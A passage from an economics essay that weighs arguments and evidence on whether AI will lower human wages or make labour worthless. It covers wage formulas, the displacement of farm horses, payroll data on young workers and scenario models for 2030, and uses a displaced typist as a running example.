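In the first row, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4), so it falls 84%. In the second, the extra capital multiplies the wage by 100^0.4, which cancels the loss. So if firms can build everything that workers need, a large increase in AI workers lowers wages only until firms have built enough for them.

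That could take a while. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a lot of planning and slow permitting. Similarly, a commenter on Tabarrok's reply wrote that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes.

The third row is more troubling because labour and capital grow 100-fold but the supply of land cannot grow. The wage is therefore multiplied by 100^(−0.2), a fall of 60%. Ana's wage would still be above her $8, but it would drop below that once labour and capital had grown about 360-fold, unless technology improved in the meantime.

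Barnett thinks something like this kept people poor for thousands of years. Farmland was scarce, technology improved slowly, and population growth pushed wages down to subsistence. But wages couldn't stay below that level, because people died and the shortage of workers raised pay again. AGI would remove this floor. AI workers need electricity instead of food, so their numbers could keep growing until a wage covered only the cost of running one. He expects that cost to fall below the cost of keeping a person alive, partly because people get tired and lose concentration.

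### The odds

In January 2025, Barnett guessed there was about a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. In setting these odds, Barnett allowed for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to hire people, and a period in which people don't trust AI with important decisions.

The formula doesn't produce these numbers and is only loosely connected to them. The long-run argument depends on technology no longer improving. Barnett notes that 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth has to stop at some point. But he also says we are far from the limits, and that improving technology could keep wages up for many years after firms have widely adopted AGI. For wages to fall below subsistence by 2125, AI would have to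 exhaust most of the possible improvements in technology within a century, or the number of AI workers would have to grow faster than technology improves.

His view has changed little since. In *Life after work*, published that October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expected full automation to make wages collapse, "potentially below subsistence level", but they gave no new odds.

### How closely AI has to resemble a worker

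Tabarrok first replies that the formula wrongly treats a thousand AIs as a thousand extra people. For AI to be a *perfect substitute* for labour, the exchange rate between the two must be the same in every task. An AI that does the work of ten software engineers must also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. He points out that even people with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other. The *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when their relative price changes, is just under 2 for these two groups and infinite for perfect substitutes.

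This makes a very large difference. The table below gives the human wage as a multiple of its starting level in an economy where people and AI start out doing equal amounts of work. Output is (AI + people)^s if they are perfect substitutes and (√AI + √people)^(2s) if their elasticity of substitution is 2. The exponent s is 1 if nothing else is scarce and 0.8 if fixed land has an exponent of 0.2, as in the earlier table.

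| | AI grows 100-fold | AI grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, nothing else scarce | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perfect substitutes, land scarce | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Elasticity of 2, nothing else scarce | 5.5 | 50 |
| Elasticity of 2, land scarce | 2.8 | 10.5 |

Wages fall only in the second row, which combines perfect substitution with an input that nobody can expand. Economists call this *decreasing returns to scale*, because doubling both people and AI less than doubles output. If a bigger economy were instead more productive, for example because people and AI could specialise more, wages would rise even with perfect substitutes.

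With land's exponent at 0.2, more AI raises wages if the elasticity is below 5 and eventually lowers them if it is above 5. Nobody can measure this elasticity for a technology that doesn't exist yet, and it could change as AI learns to do more of what people do. Tabarrok says he would worry if robotics advanced rapidly while AI's intelligence stalled. Fairly expensive robots with human-like minds could then replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

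### Tools for people or machines that work alone

The second reply is that technology and capital make people more productive. Food has become very cheap, but farmers still earn a living because a tractor lets each of them grow much more. Tabarrok adds that wages have risen while the number of human workers has grown greatly, even though other humans are perfect substitutes. Barnett accepts this history and disagrees mainly about how long technology can keep ahead of a growing supply of labor.

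The reply has a gap, though, because not all capital helps workers. Acemoglu (2024) sets out the standard result that more capital always raises wages, given competition and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). He then explains that this result requires firms to keep using the same techniques. If more capital leads them to switch, workers can lose.

A model in the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the horse comparison, shows how wages could fall even as the economy as a whole gets richer. Firms can spend money on tools for people or on machines that work without them. If a dollar spent on those machines starts to earn eight times as much as before, firms will buy tools for people only if the tools earn eight times as much too. That happens when each worker has so little equipment that a bit more is very useful. With capital's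 exponent at 0.4, and with land playing no part, workers end up with a thirty-second of their old equipment and a quarter of their old pay.

Pay holds steady in this model only if the technology people use improves at least 0.4 times as fast as the independent machines. If those machines improve by 10% a year, the technology people use has to improve by 4% a year. The essay raises the concern that it will keep improving at 1% to 2%.

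Tabarrok's third reply is that people will own the AI and spend the proceeds on things other people make. When search engines made research cheaper, users spent most of the savings on restaurants and health care rather than on search engines. He places less weight on relational work, where customers want a human, though he thinks it will help. He says this could fail if people spent most of their lives in virtual reality, competing for status goods that only AI could make, because little of their money would then reach human workers.

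### What happened to the horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, but machines eventually replaced them anyway. Before that, machines increased demand for horses for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833, after the railway opened. But the railways needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

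*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traces how petrol tractors replaced horses and mules on American farms. The number of these animals peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960.

| Pulling power on American farms | 1920 | 1940 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From animals (million horsepower) | 21.0 | 13.6 | 3.0 |
| From tractors (million horsepower) | 2.5 | 25.0 | 86.3 |
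| Tractors' share | 11% | 65% | 97% |

The essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage failed. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or carry 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. On a farm with three acres to plough in a day, using the horse for one of them frees the tractor to carry another 10 ton-miles.

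If, to use invented prices, carrying goods earns 12 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth $1.20 a day. The horse costs 90 cents a day to keep, 50 cents for feed and 40 cents for care, so the farmer keeps it. Then engines become common and the price of carrying goods halves, which makes the horse's work worth 60 cents a day. The price of feed halves too, but the horse still costs 65 cents a day to keep. The farmer is now better off without it, although it works as hard as ever and still has its comparative advantage.

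The real prices moved in much the same way. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and hay cost half as much in 1930 as in 1910. Tractors helped make feed cheap by reducing the demand for it. A farm horse needed the crops from about three acres a year, and the cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. But horses also took time to look after. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year of animal care, on top of 940 million hours in the fields. In the essay's discussion, its author suspects that these other costs, which correspond to the overhead of employing a person, did more than feed to make horses uneconomic.

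Tabarrok argues that horses differed from people because engines were close to perfect substitutes for them, equally superior at every task. That was true eventually, but not at first. Early tractors could plough but couldn't work among growing crops, and in 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, while under 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. Engineers removed the horse's remaining advantages one at a time. A general-purpose tractor came out in 1924, and rubber tyres in the 1930s let tractors do the hauling. Horses kept working for about two more decades because tractors couldn't yet fully replace them, which is a reason to doubt that imperfect substitution will protect people permanently.

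The other differences he gives between horses and people hold up better. Many ploughmen learned to drive tractors, which no horse could do. People can also own tractors and spend the extra income they bring in, and they can vote for laws that protect their jobs. But of these advantages, only the ability to use new tools and learn new work directly raises what an hour of a person's labour is worth to an employer.

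The horse population also adjusted in a way that the human population presumably won't. It declined mostly because breeders produced fewer foals when the price of a grown horse fell below the cost of raising one. Farmers let many of their old animals live out their lives, and in 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms.

### Could workers as a group end up poorer?

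Restrepo's result that total wages don't end up below their pre-AI level rests on a comparison with what workers could produce without AI. Suppose 1,000 people made everything by their own labour before AI and earned $20 an hour on average. Ten of them, with the same mix of skills as the whole group, could make a hundredth as much, or $200 an hour between them. After AI arrives, employers offer an average of $12. Those ten now add only $120 an hour to the economy, but they could leave, work the old way without AI, and produce $200. Anyone who organised this would make a profit, so competition has to push the average wage back up to at least $20.

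The argument would still work if AI were a thousand times better than people at every task, because people could keep doing what they did before. It assumes only competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so that a small group can do on a smaller scale what the whole economy did.

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) reach a similar result with a different argument. Say a worker using rented machines produces $50 worth of goods an hour and the machines cost $15 an hour to rent, which leaves $35 for the worker. A new technology then raises output to $60. If the machines' owners kept the extra $10, machines would earn more than the usual return, and firms would build more of them until the return fell. The extra $10 goes to the worker instead, because firms can't build more workers.

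Caselli and Manning prove that under these conditions new technology raises the average real wage, as long as investment goods such as machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In practice, machines and other investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper. But the proof also depends on a constant interest rate. In the model with tools and independent machines, the return on capital rose eightfold and stayed there, so workers lost. Caselli and Manning say that wages could fall if new technology raised the interest rate, though they don't see why it would.

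### When people and AI compete for land

Restrepo's group of ten needs only its own labour, but real people also need land to live on and grow food. Suppose each member of the group farms an acre, produces $24 an hour and pays $4 an hour in rent, which leaves the original $20. If AI companies want the land for data centres and solar panels and bid the rent up to $18, the farmer keeps $6, which is less than Ana needs to live on. If they bid it up to $30, the rent is more than everything the acre produces. Leaving the AI economy then no longer works, because the people who leave still have to outbid AI companies for land. The same goes for electricity, and for tools if the return on independent machines has made capital expensive.

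Restrepo acknowledges this exception but expects it to matter less than it might seem, because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and income from land together would still rise, and people own the land. In the example, a farmer who owns the acre used to make $24 an hour from working it and can now get $30 from renting it out, and only the tenant is worse off.

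Barnett's formula shows how big this gap could get. In an example economy, output starts at 100, of which workers receive 50, owners of capital 30 and landowners 20. If labour and capital grow 100-fold while land stays the same, output rises to nearly 4,000, of which human workers receive about 20 and landowners about 800. Wages and rent together rise from 70 to more than 800, while wages alone fall by 60%.

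This overstates the problem at present, since owners of land and other natural resources get much less than 20% of income. With land's exponent at 0.05, the same expansion would lower wages by 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would offset the loss. But the formula keeps landowners' share of income the same however scarce land becomes. If firms found it hard to operate with less land per worker, that share would rise and wages would fall further.

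### Who loses when the total rises

Even where these results hold, they are about workers as a group. If ten people each earn $20 an hour, their total is $200. AI could raise one person's pay to $160 and cut the other nine to $5, and the total would rise to $205. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose, and that some might find no demand for their work even at a wage of zero. They prove only that at least one type of worker must gain.

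Leaving the AI economy doesn't help the nine, because that option works for a group with the same mix of skills as the old economy. Ten typists don't have that mix, so they can't provide one another with food, housing and nursing care.

Caselli and Manning describe two ways for everyone to gain. A government could tax the winners and pay the losers, or workers could move freely between occupations, so that wages in all of them would rise together. They justify the second by saying that people choose an occupation at the start of their careers, but that does little to help someone who is already mid-career.

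### If goods become cheap too

Barnett's formula gives the real wage, so it already accounts for any extent to which cheaper goods would make up for lower pay.

The objection is strongest in Caselli and Manning's extreme case, where firms can build robots identical to people and nothing else is scarce. Labour then no longer limits production, and in the long run wages and prices both fall to zero. They call this "total abundance" and say their model isn't suited to studying how an economy would get there.

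If land is scarce, some prices fall and others rise. Suppose half the price of a $1 loaf of bread pays for the land that grew the wheat. In the example where landowners' income went from 20 to about 800, rent rose 40-fold, so the land for one loaf would cost $20. Ana's $10 an hour would buy half a loaf, down from 26 loaves before, however cheap entertainment and software had become. Farmers would find ways to use less land, which would lower the price, but food would still be one of the last things to get cheap. Barnett gives a similar example in which AI makes land so expensive that people can't earn enough to eat, though he calls it very speculative.

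Other income could make up for lost wages. Barnett and colleagues argue that a tenfold rise in output, which they consider a conservative estimate, would let the United States lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They have an interest in this argument because they run a company whose stated goal is full automation as soon as possible. They concede that people who own almost nothing and live only on their wages could live badly or even starve. They consider that risk small for citizens of high-income democracies, which have spent more on welfare as they have grown richer, but most people live in other countries.

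## What the distinction changes for displaced workers

A displaced worker needs to know whether anyone will still pay for her old work and, if not, whether anyone will pay for something else she can do. Ana, the typist, earned $26 an hour, or $52,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. She could earn $18 an hour in a warehouse and needs the equivalent of $8 an hour to live on.

### Ana's loss in three cases

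Suppose software makes transcripts cheaper and typing now pays $20 an hour. Ana's work is devalued, but she stays and loses $12,000 a year. If typing paid only $12 an hour, she would move to the warehouse and lose $16,000 a year, but she could keep typing until the new job started, so she would never be without pay.

Now suppose typing is worthless, but warehouses still need people. Ana again ends up $16,000 a year worse off, but this time she earns nothing while she looks. A three-month search costs her $13,000 and a thirteen-month search costs $56,000. Over the first two years, she loses a total of $41,000 with the short search and $71,000 with the long one. The damage can also outlast the search. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* cites research by Danny Yagan showing that the Great Recession did more lasting harm to the people and regions most exposed to it.

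In the third case, AI and robots have lowered the value of everything Ana could do, and her best offer anywhere is $6 an hour. Barnett gave this outcome a one in three chance of arriving within 20 years. Working full time, she earns $12,000 a year, $4,000 less than she needs, and she won't find anything better by looking harder.

On the day she loses her job, Ana can't easily tell the second case from the third, because in both nobody wants to hire a typist. She can find out only by applying for other work, and by then she may have spent her savings on the wrong remedy.

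### Which measures help in which case

The table uses invented amounts to show what several kinds of help would do for her. The course takes six months and prepares her for a job paying $24 an hour. *Wage insurance* pays a displaced worker part of the difference between her old and new pay for a limited time.

| Measure | Typing pays $20 | Typing is worthless, warehouse pays $18 | No job pays more than $6 |
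|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search help | Little use, since she has a job | Worth $3,000 for each month it takes off the search | Finds her a $6 job sooner |
| Course costing $5,000 | Pays for itself in about three years | Pays for itself in about two years | No $24 job to train for |
| Wage insurance for half the lost pay, for two years | Nothing, if it covers only people who change jobs | Raises $18 to $22 | Raises $6 to $16, then ends |
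| $16,000 a year from shares in AI or from the government | More than covers her loss | Supports her while she searches | Covers her living costs |

Retraining pays off only if the new job lasts. Ana gives up $18,000 in warehouse pay and spends $5,000 on fees, then earns $12,000 a year more than she would have at the warehouse. If AI takes over the new job after 18 months, she would have been better off going straight to the warehouse. Rapid progress in AI therefore increases the number of people who need retraining and makes each course a worse investment. Pay in the new job will also fall if thousands of other typists take the same course.

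Wage insurance gives Ana a reason to accept the warehouse job quickly instead of holding out for $26. But it pays nothing until somebody hires her, so it doesn't help her through a long search. In the third case, nearly everyone would claim it and few people would earn enough to fund it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends testing wage insurance and applied training because nobody knows which forecast is right. Both are sensible preparations for the second case, but neither would help much in the third.

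The last row of the table looks good in every column because no column shows the cost. If labour in general has kept its value and AI has added little to output, a $16,000 payment to every adult has to come largely out of other workers' wages. Most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing, and it would not directly address Ana's real difficulty, which was finding the warehouse job. The payment becomes easier to afford when AI has made the economy much richer, which is also when more people might need it.

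Shared ownership of AI is useful as insurance because the shares should be worth most when machines are earning what workers used to earn. But Ana would have to own them before she lost her job. At a 6.5% annual return, she would need about $246,000 in shares to receive $16,000 a year. Chandar expects more people to own capital as it becomes more valuable, and wants governments to make that easy. One reader of his essay objected that share prices would rise as soon as investors expected the profits, so the gains would go to people who already owned shares. In that case, workers without savings would benefit only if someone gave them a stake or the government held one for them.

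Governments can also tie the payment to work. Chandar imagines a government that gives a million dollars a year to anyone who works 40 hours a week, and expects that many people would do so. A far smaller top-up would help Ana in the third case, since $4 on top of her $6 wage brings her to $10. But if her work were worthless in the strict sense, no employer would take her on even for free, so she could not collect a payment that required a job.

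### Who has lost work so far

Most of the evidence up to late 2026 is about people whom employers didn't hire, and much less is about people who lost a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could speed up.

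Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the three less exposed groups rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the exposed groups and 110 in the others by the end, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

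Firms mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by letting more of them go. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and the rate at which they left fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. When telephone exchanges switched to dialling, existing operators lost the most and younger women found other jobs, but this time people who already had jobs have been safer than newcomers.

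Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on whether people hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude or get help with them. Where people mostly handed tasks over, young workers' employment fell. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Where people mostly used Claude for help, they found no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' work and makes experienced people more productive.

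Pay changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, so some pay cuts could be missing from the figures.

It isn't clear how much of the employment gap AI caused. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may have hurt graduates in particular, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

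The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already shrinking back before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 they had roughly returned to their earlier position relative to other work, so the later fall was much more than a correction. A more serious problem is that a large government survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, while the ADP data show 13. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

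### What the French and Canadian studies add

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France (*Generative AI*, Banque de France, October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and total employment is similar in firms that report using AI intensively and in other firms.

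According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the drop amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28% and reports that jobs are easier to automate the more they can be done from home. In the American data, adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap for young workers only slightly, so remote work can't explain most of that gap.

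Canada looks different. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). That doesn't rule out damage in a few occupations, because small losses can disappear in a national average.

Other reviews are similarly cautious. In the European Central Bank article *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) judged that AI has had a muted effect on total employment so far, but that evidence of harm to particular groups is growing. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar harm to the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine the total effect, because too little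 time had passed and few firms used AI heavily.

Together, these studies are good evidence that labour in general has not become worthless. They are much weaker evidence on whether beginners' work in exposed occupations is devalued or worthless. Suppose a company starts graduates at $28 an hour, and AI reduces the value a beginner adds from $30 an hour to $24. If the company is reluctant to lower its starting pay, it may stop hiring beginners. Its payroll records would then show fewer young workers on the same pay as before, just as they would if beginners added nothing. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether the company would hire beginners at $20, which payroll data don't record.

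The pattern also creates a gap in the usual help for displaced workers. A 23-year-old who is never hired has no previous wage to insure and may not qualify for a programme that requires a redundancy notice.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models lower pay and lost jobs as two outcomes of the same shock. The paper was published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude. The model assumes that AI can automate cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers, but not other occupations, such as building and driving.

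The calculation starts with the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by 2030, multiplied by how widely people use it for them. Firms hand some of these tasks over to AI completely and give workers AI tools for the rest. They therefore need fewer cognitive workers, and the wage that would keep all of those workers employed falls. Pay closes only half the gap to that wage each year, so firms lay off the workers they won't employ at current pay. Those workers look for both cognitive and other work, but they are much less likely to find a job outside cognitive work.

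| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Economic growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
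| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The middle results were close to the substantial scenario.

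Even the extreme scenario is a version of Ana's second case. Typing counts as cognitive work and warehouse work doesn't, so her $18 alternative would pay about $24, nearly her old wage. Her difficulty would be moving into that job. Korinek and colleagues told survey respondents that a normal job search takes three months. By their conversion, moving to a new occupation takes about three months in the modest scenario, six in the substantial one and thirteen in the extreme one. Ana's chances of making the move are better than most, because 28% of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job find it outside the cognitive group, compared with 10% of managers and professionals.

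The model probably understates how hard it is to change jobs. In it, a software engineer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the first day, but research on displaced workers finds that those who get new jobs lose 10% to 20% of their pay, mostly because they change occupation. The model also assumes no rapid progress in robots before 2030, which protects the jobs that laid-off office workers move into. If robots could do warehouse work too, the scenario would start to look like the third case.

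Wages also depend on how quickly firms can add equipment. If adding it is harder than in the model's main version, average pay in the extreme scenario is 9% below its no-AI level instead of 10% above it, and owners of capital receive more of the gain.

### Lower pay and unemployment from the same loss

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly cognitive pay adjusts, and left the technology unchanged.

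| Share of the pay gap that closes each year | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% |

In the top row, nearly everyone works, but for much less. In the bottom row, pay is higher than it would have been without AI, but almost a quarter of cognitive workers have no job. AI has harmed these workers despite the higher pay, but their work is not worthless, because the top row shows that employers would hire nearly all of them at a low enough wage.

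When pay is slow to fall, devalued work therefore shows up as less hiring at unchanged pay, as in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also that AI may be taking over expert tasks in some jobs and simple ones in others, so that its effects on pay cancel out. Freelance platforms offer a partial check because their prices can change quickly. Translators on them lost work without a significant fall in price, which is harder to attribute to slow-moving pay, though an average price leaves out the jobs clients stopped posting.

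The right remedy also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If it adjusts quickly, cognitive workers need their wages topped up, and help with job searches is nearly useless. If it adjusts slowly, they need income while unemployed and help to move. In the main version of the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology, and that there was little compensation after Chinese imports hit American manufacturing regions.

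There may not always be enough money to compensate workers. Under one set of assumptions, in which AI replaces many people without becoming much better than they are at the work, compensating cognitive workers takes 84% of the economy's gains.

### What economists disagree about

Tawil traces the disagreement over AI and jobs to how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strong job creation will be. He places Korinek among the "alarmed", who expect reliable AI within five to ten years and weak job creation. Korinek has written that if AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Tawil describes David Autor as a conditional optimist, who thinks AI could create many new jobs but doesn't consider this likely unless people work towards it. He places Daron Acemoglu in a "patient" group that expects reliable AI to take longer than ten years and job creation to be moderate.

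Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab and her co-authors as evidence that jobs exposed to AI had not declined widely. Their own figures for workers of all ages show the same. This is consistent with Korinek's scenarios, because nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027. The labour market of 2026 should look much the same whether the modest or the extreme scenario for 2030 proves right.

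Korinek and Autor disagree about whether people or machines will get the new tasks, a question the data may soon address. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the pace of automation over the next 30 years. A return to the earlier rate would support Autor's hopes, while a fall towards zero would leave workers leaving one occupation with fewer new ones to enter.

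Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute argue that this debate distracts from the real problem. They point to the decline of unions and a federal minimum wage that has lost value, and say the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. They may well be right about devalued work, because a strong union could win an underpaid worker a raise even after AI had lowered the value of her work.

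Bargaining can do less for a typist whose work is worthless, though it might win a better redundancy payment. Weak bargaining power also doesn't explain the recent evidence very well. It should hold down pay across many occupations, but the ADP data show stable pay and job losses concentrated among beginners in occupations where AI does the work.

Economists can agree about AI's effects and still forecast different employment totals, or forecast the same total for different reasons. The Wall Street Journal asked a panel of economists whether AI would change the number of jobs, and Chandar, who took part, reports that five predicted a loss, eight no change and two a gain. He predicted a loss, but only because he expects AI to make people rich enough to choose to work less. A fall in employment would be good news if it happened for that reason, but very bad news if people stopped working because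 nobody would hire them.

### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

The most useful figure would be what displaced workers earn a few years later, compared with similar people who kept their jobs. It would have to include bonuses and count people without jobs as earning nothing, because averaging only those who found work leaves out the worst losses.

| Measurement | Old work devalued | Old work worthless, other work still valuable | Labour in general losing its value |
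|---|---|---|---|
| Where displaced workers find jobs | Often in the same occupation, for less | In other occupations | In few places, at very low pay |
| Their pay over time | Lower, but without a long gap | Nothing at first, then a partial recovery | Falls and doesn't recover |
| Pay in the occupations they enter | Little change | Steady or rising | Falling |
| What happens when employers cut starting pay | Hiring recovers | Hiring doesn't recover | Hiring recovers only at pay too low to live on |

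The payroll data can't supply most of this, because they cover jobs at firms that use ADP, and a person who leaves for another employer may drop out of the data. Feigenbaum and Gross could track telephone operators only between censuses, ten years apart. Tax records that link each person's jobs could provide the same information within a year or two, if governments let researchers use them.

Young people who never got a first job need a separate comparison, for example between graduates of the same age who trained for occupations more and less exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups are exposed and which could adapt if they lost their jobs. Their approach could show where to send help, although its predictions about who will cope can't yet be checked.

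Pay in the jobs that displaced workers move into may be the earliest sign of the third case. In the extreme scenario, a shortage of non-office workers raises their pay by a third. If many office workers moved to warehouses, building sites and care homes, and pay there fell while the economy grew quickly, retraining them for those jobs would no longer be enough.
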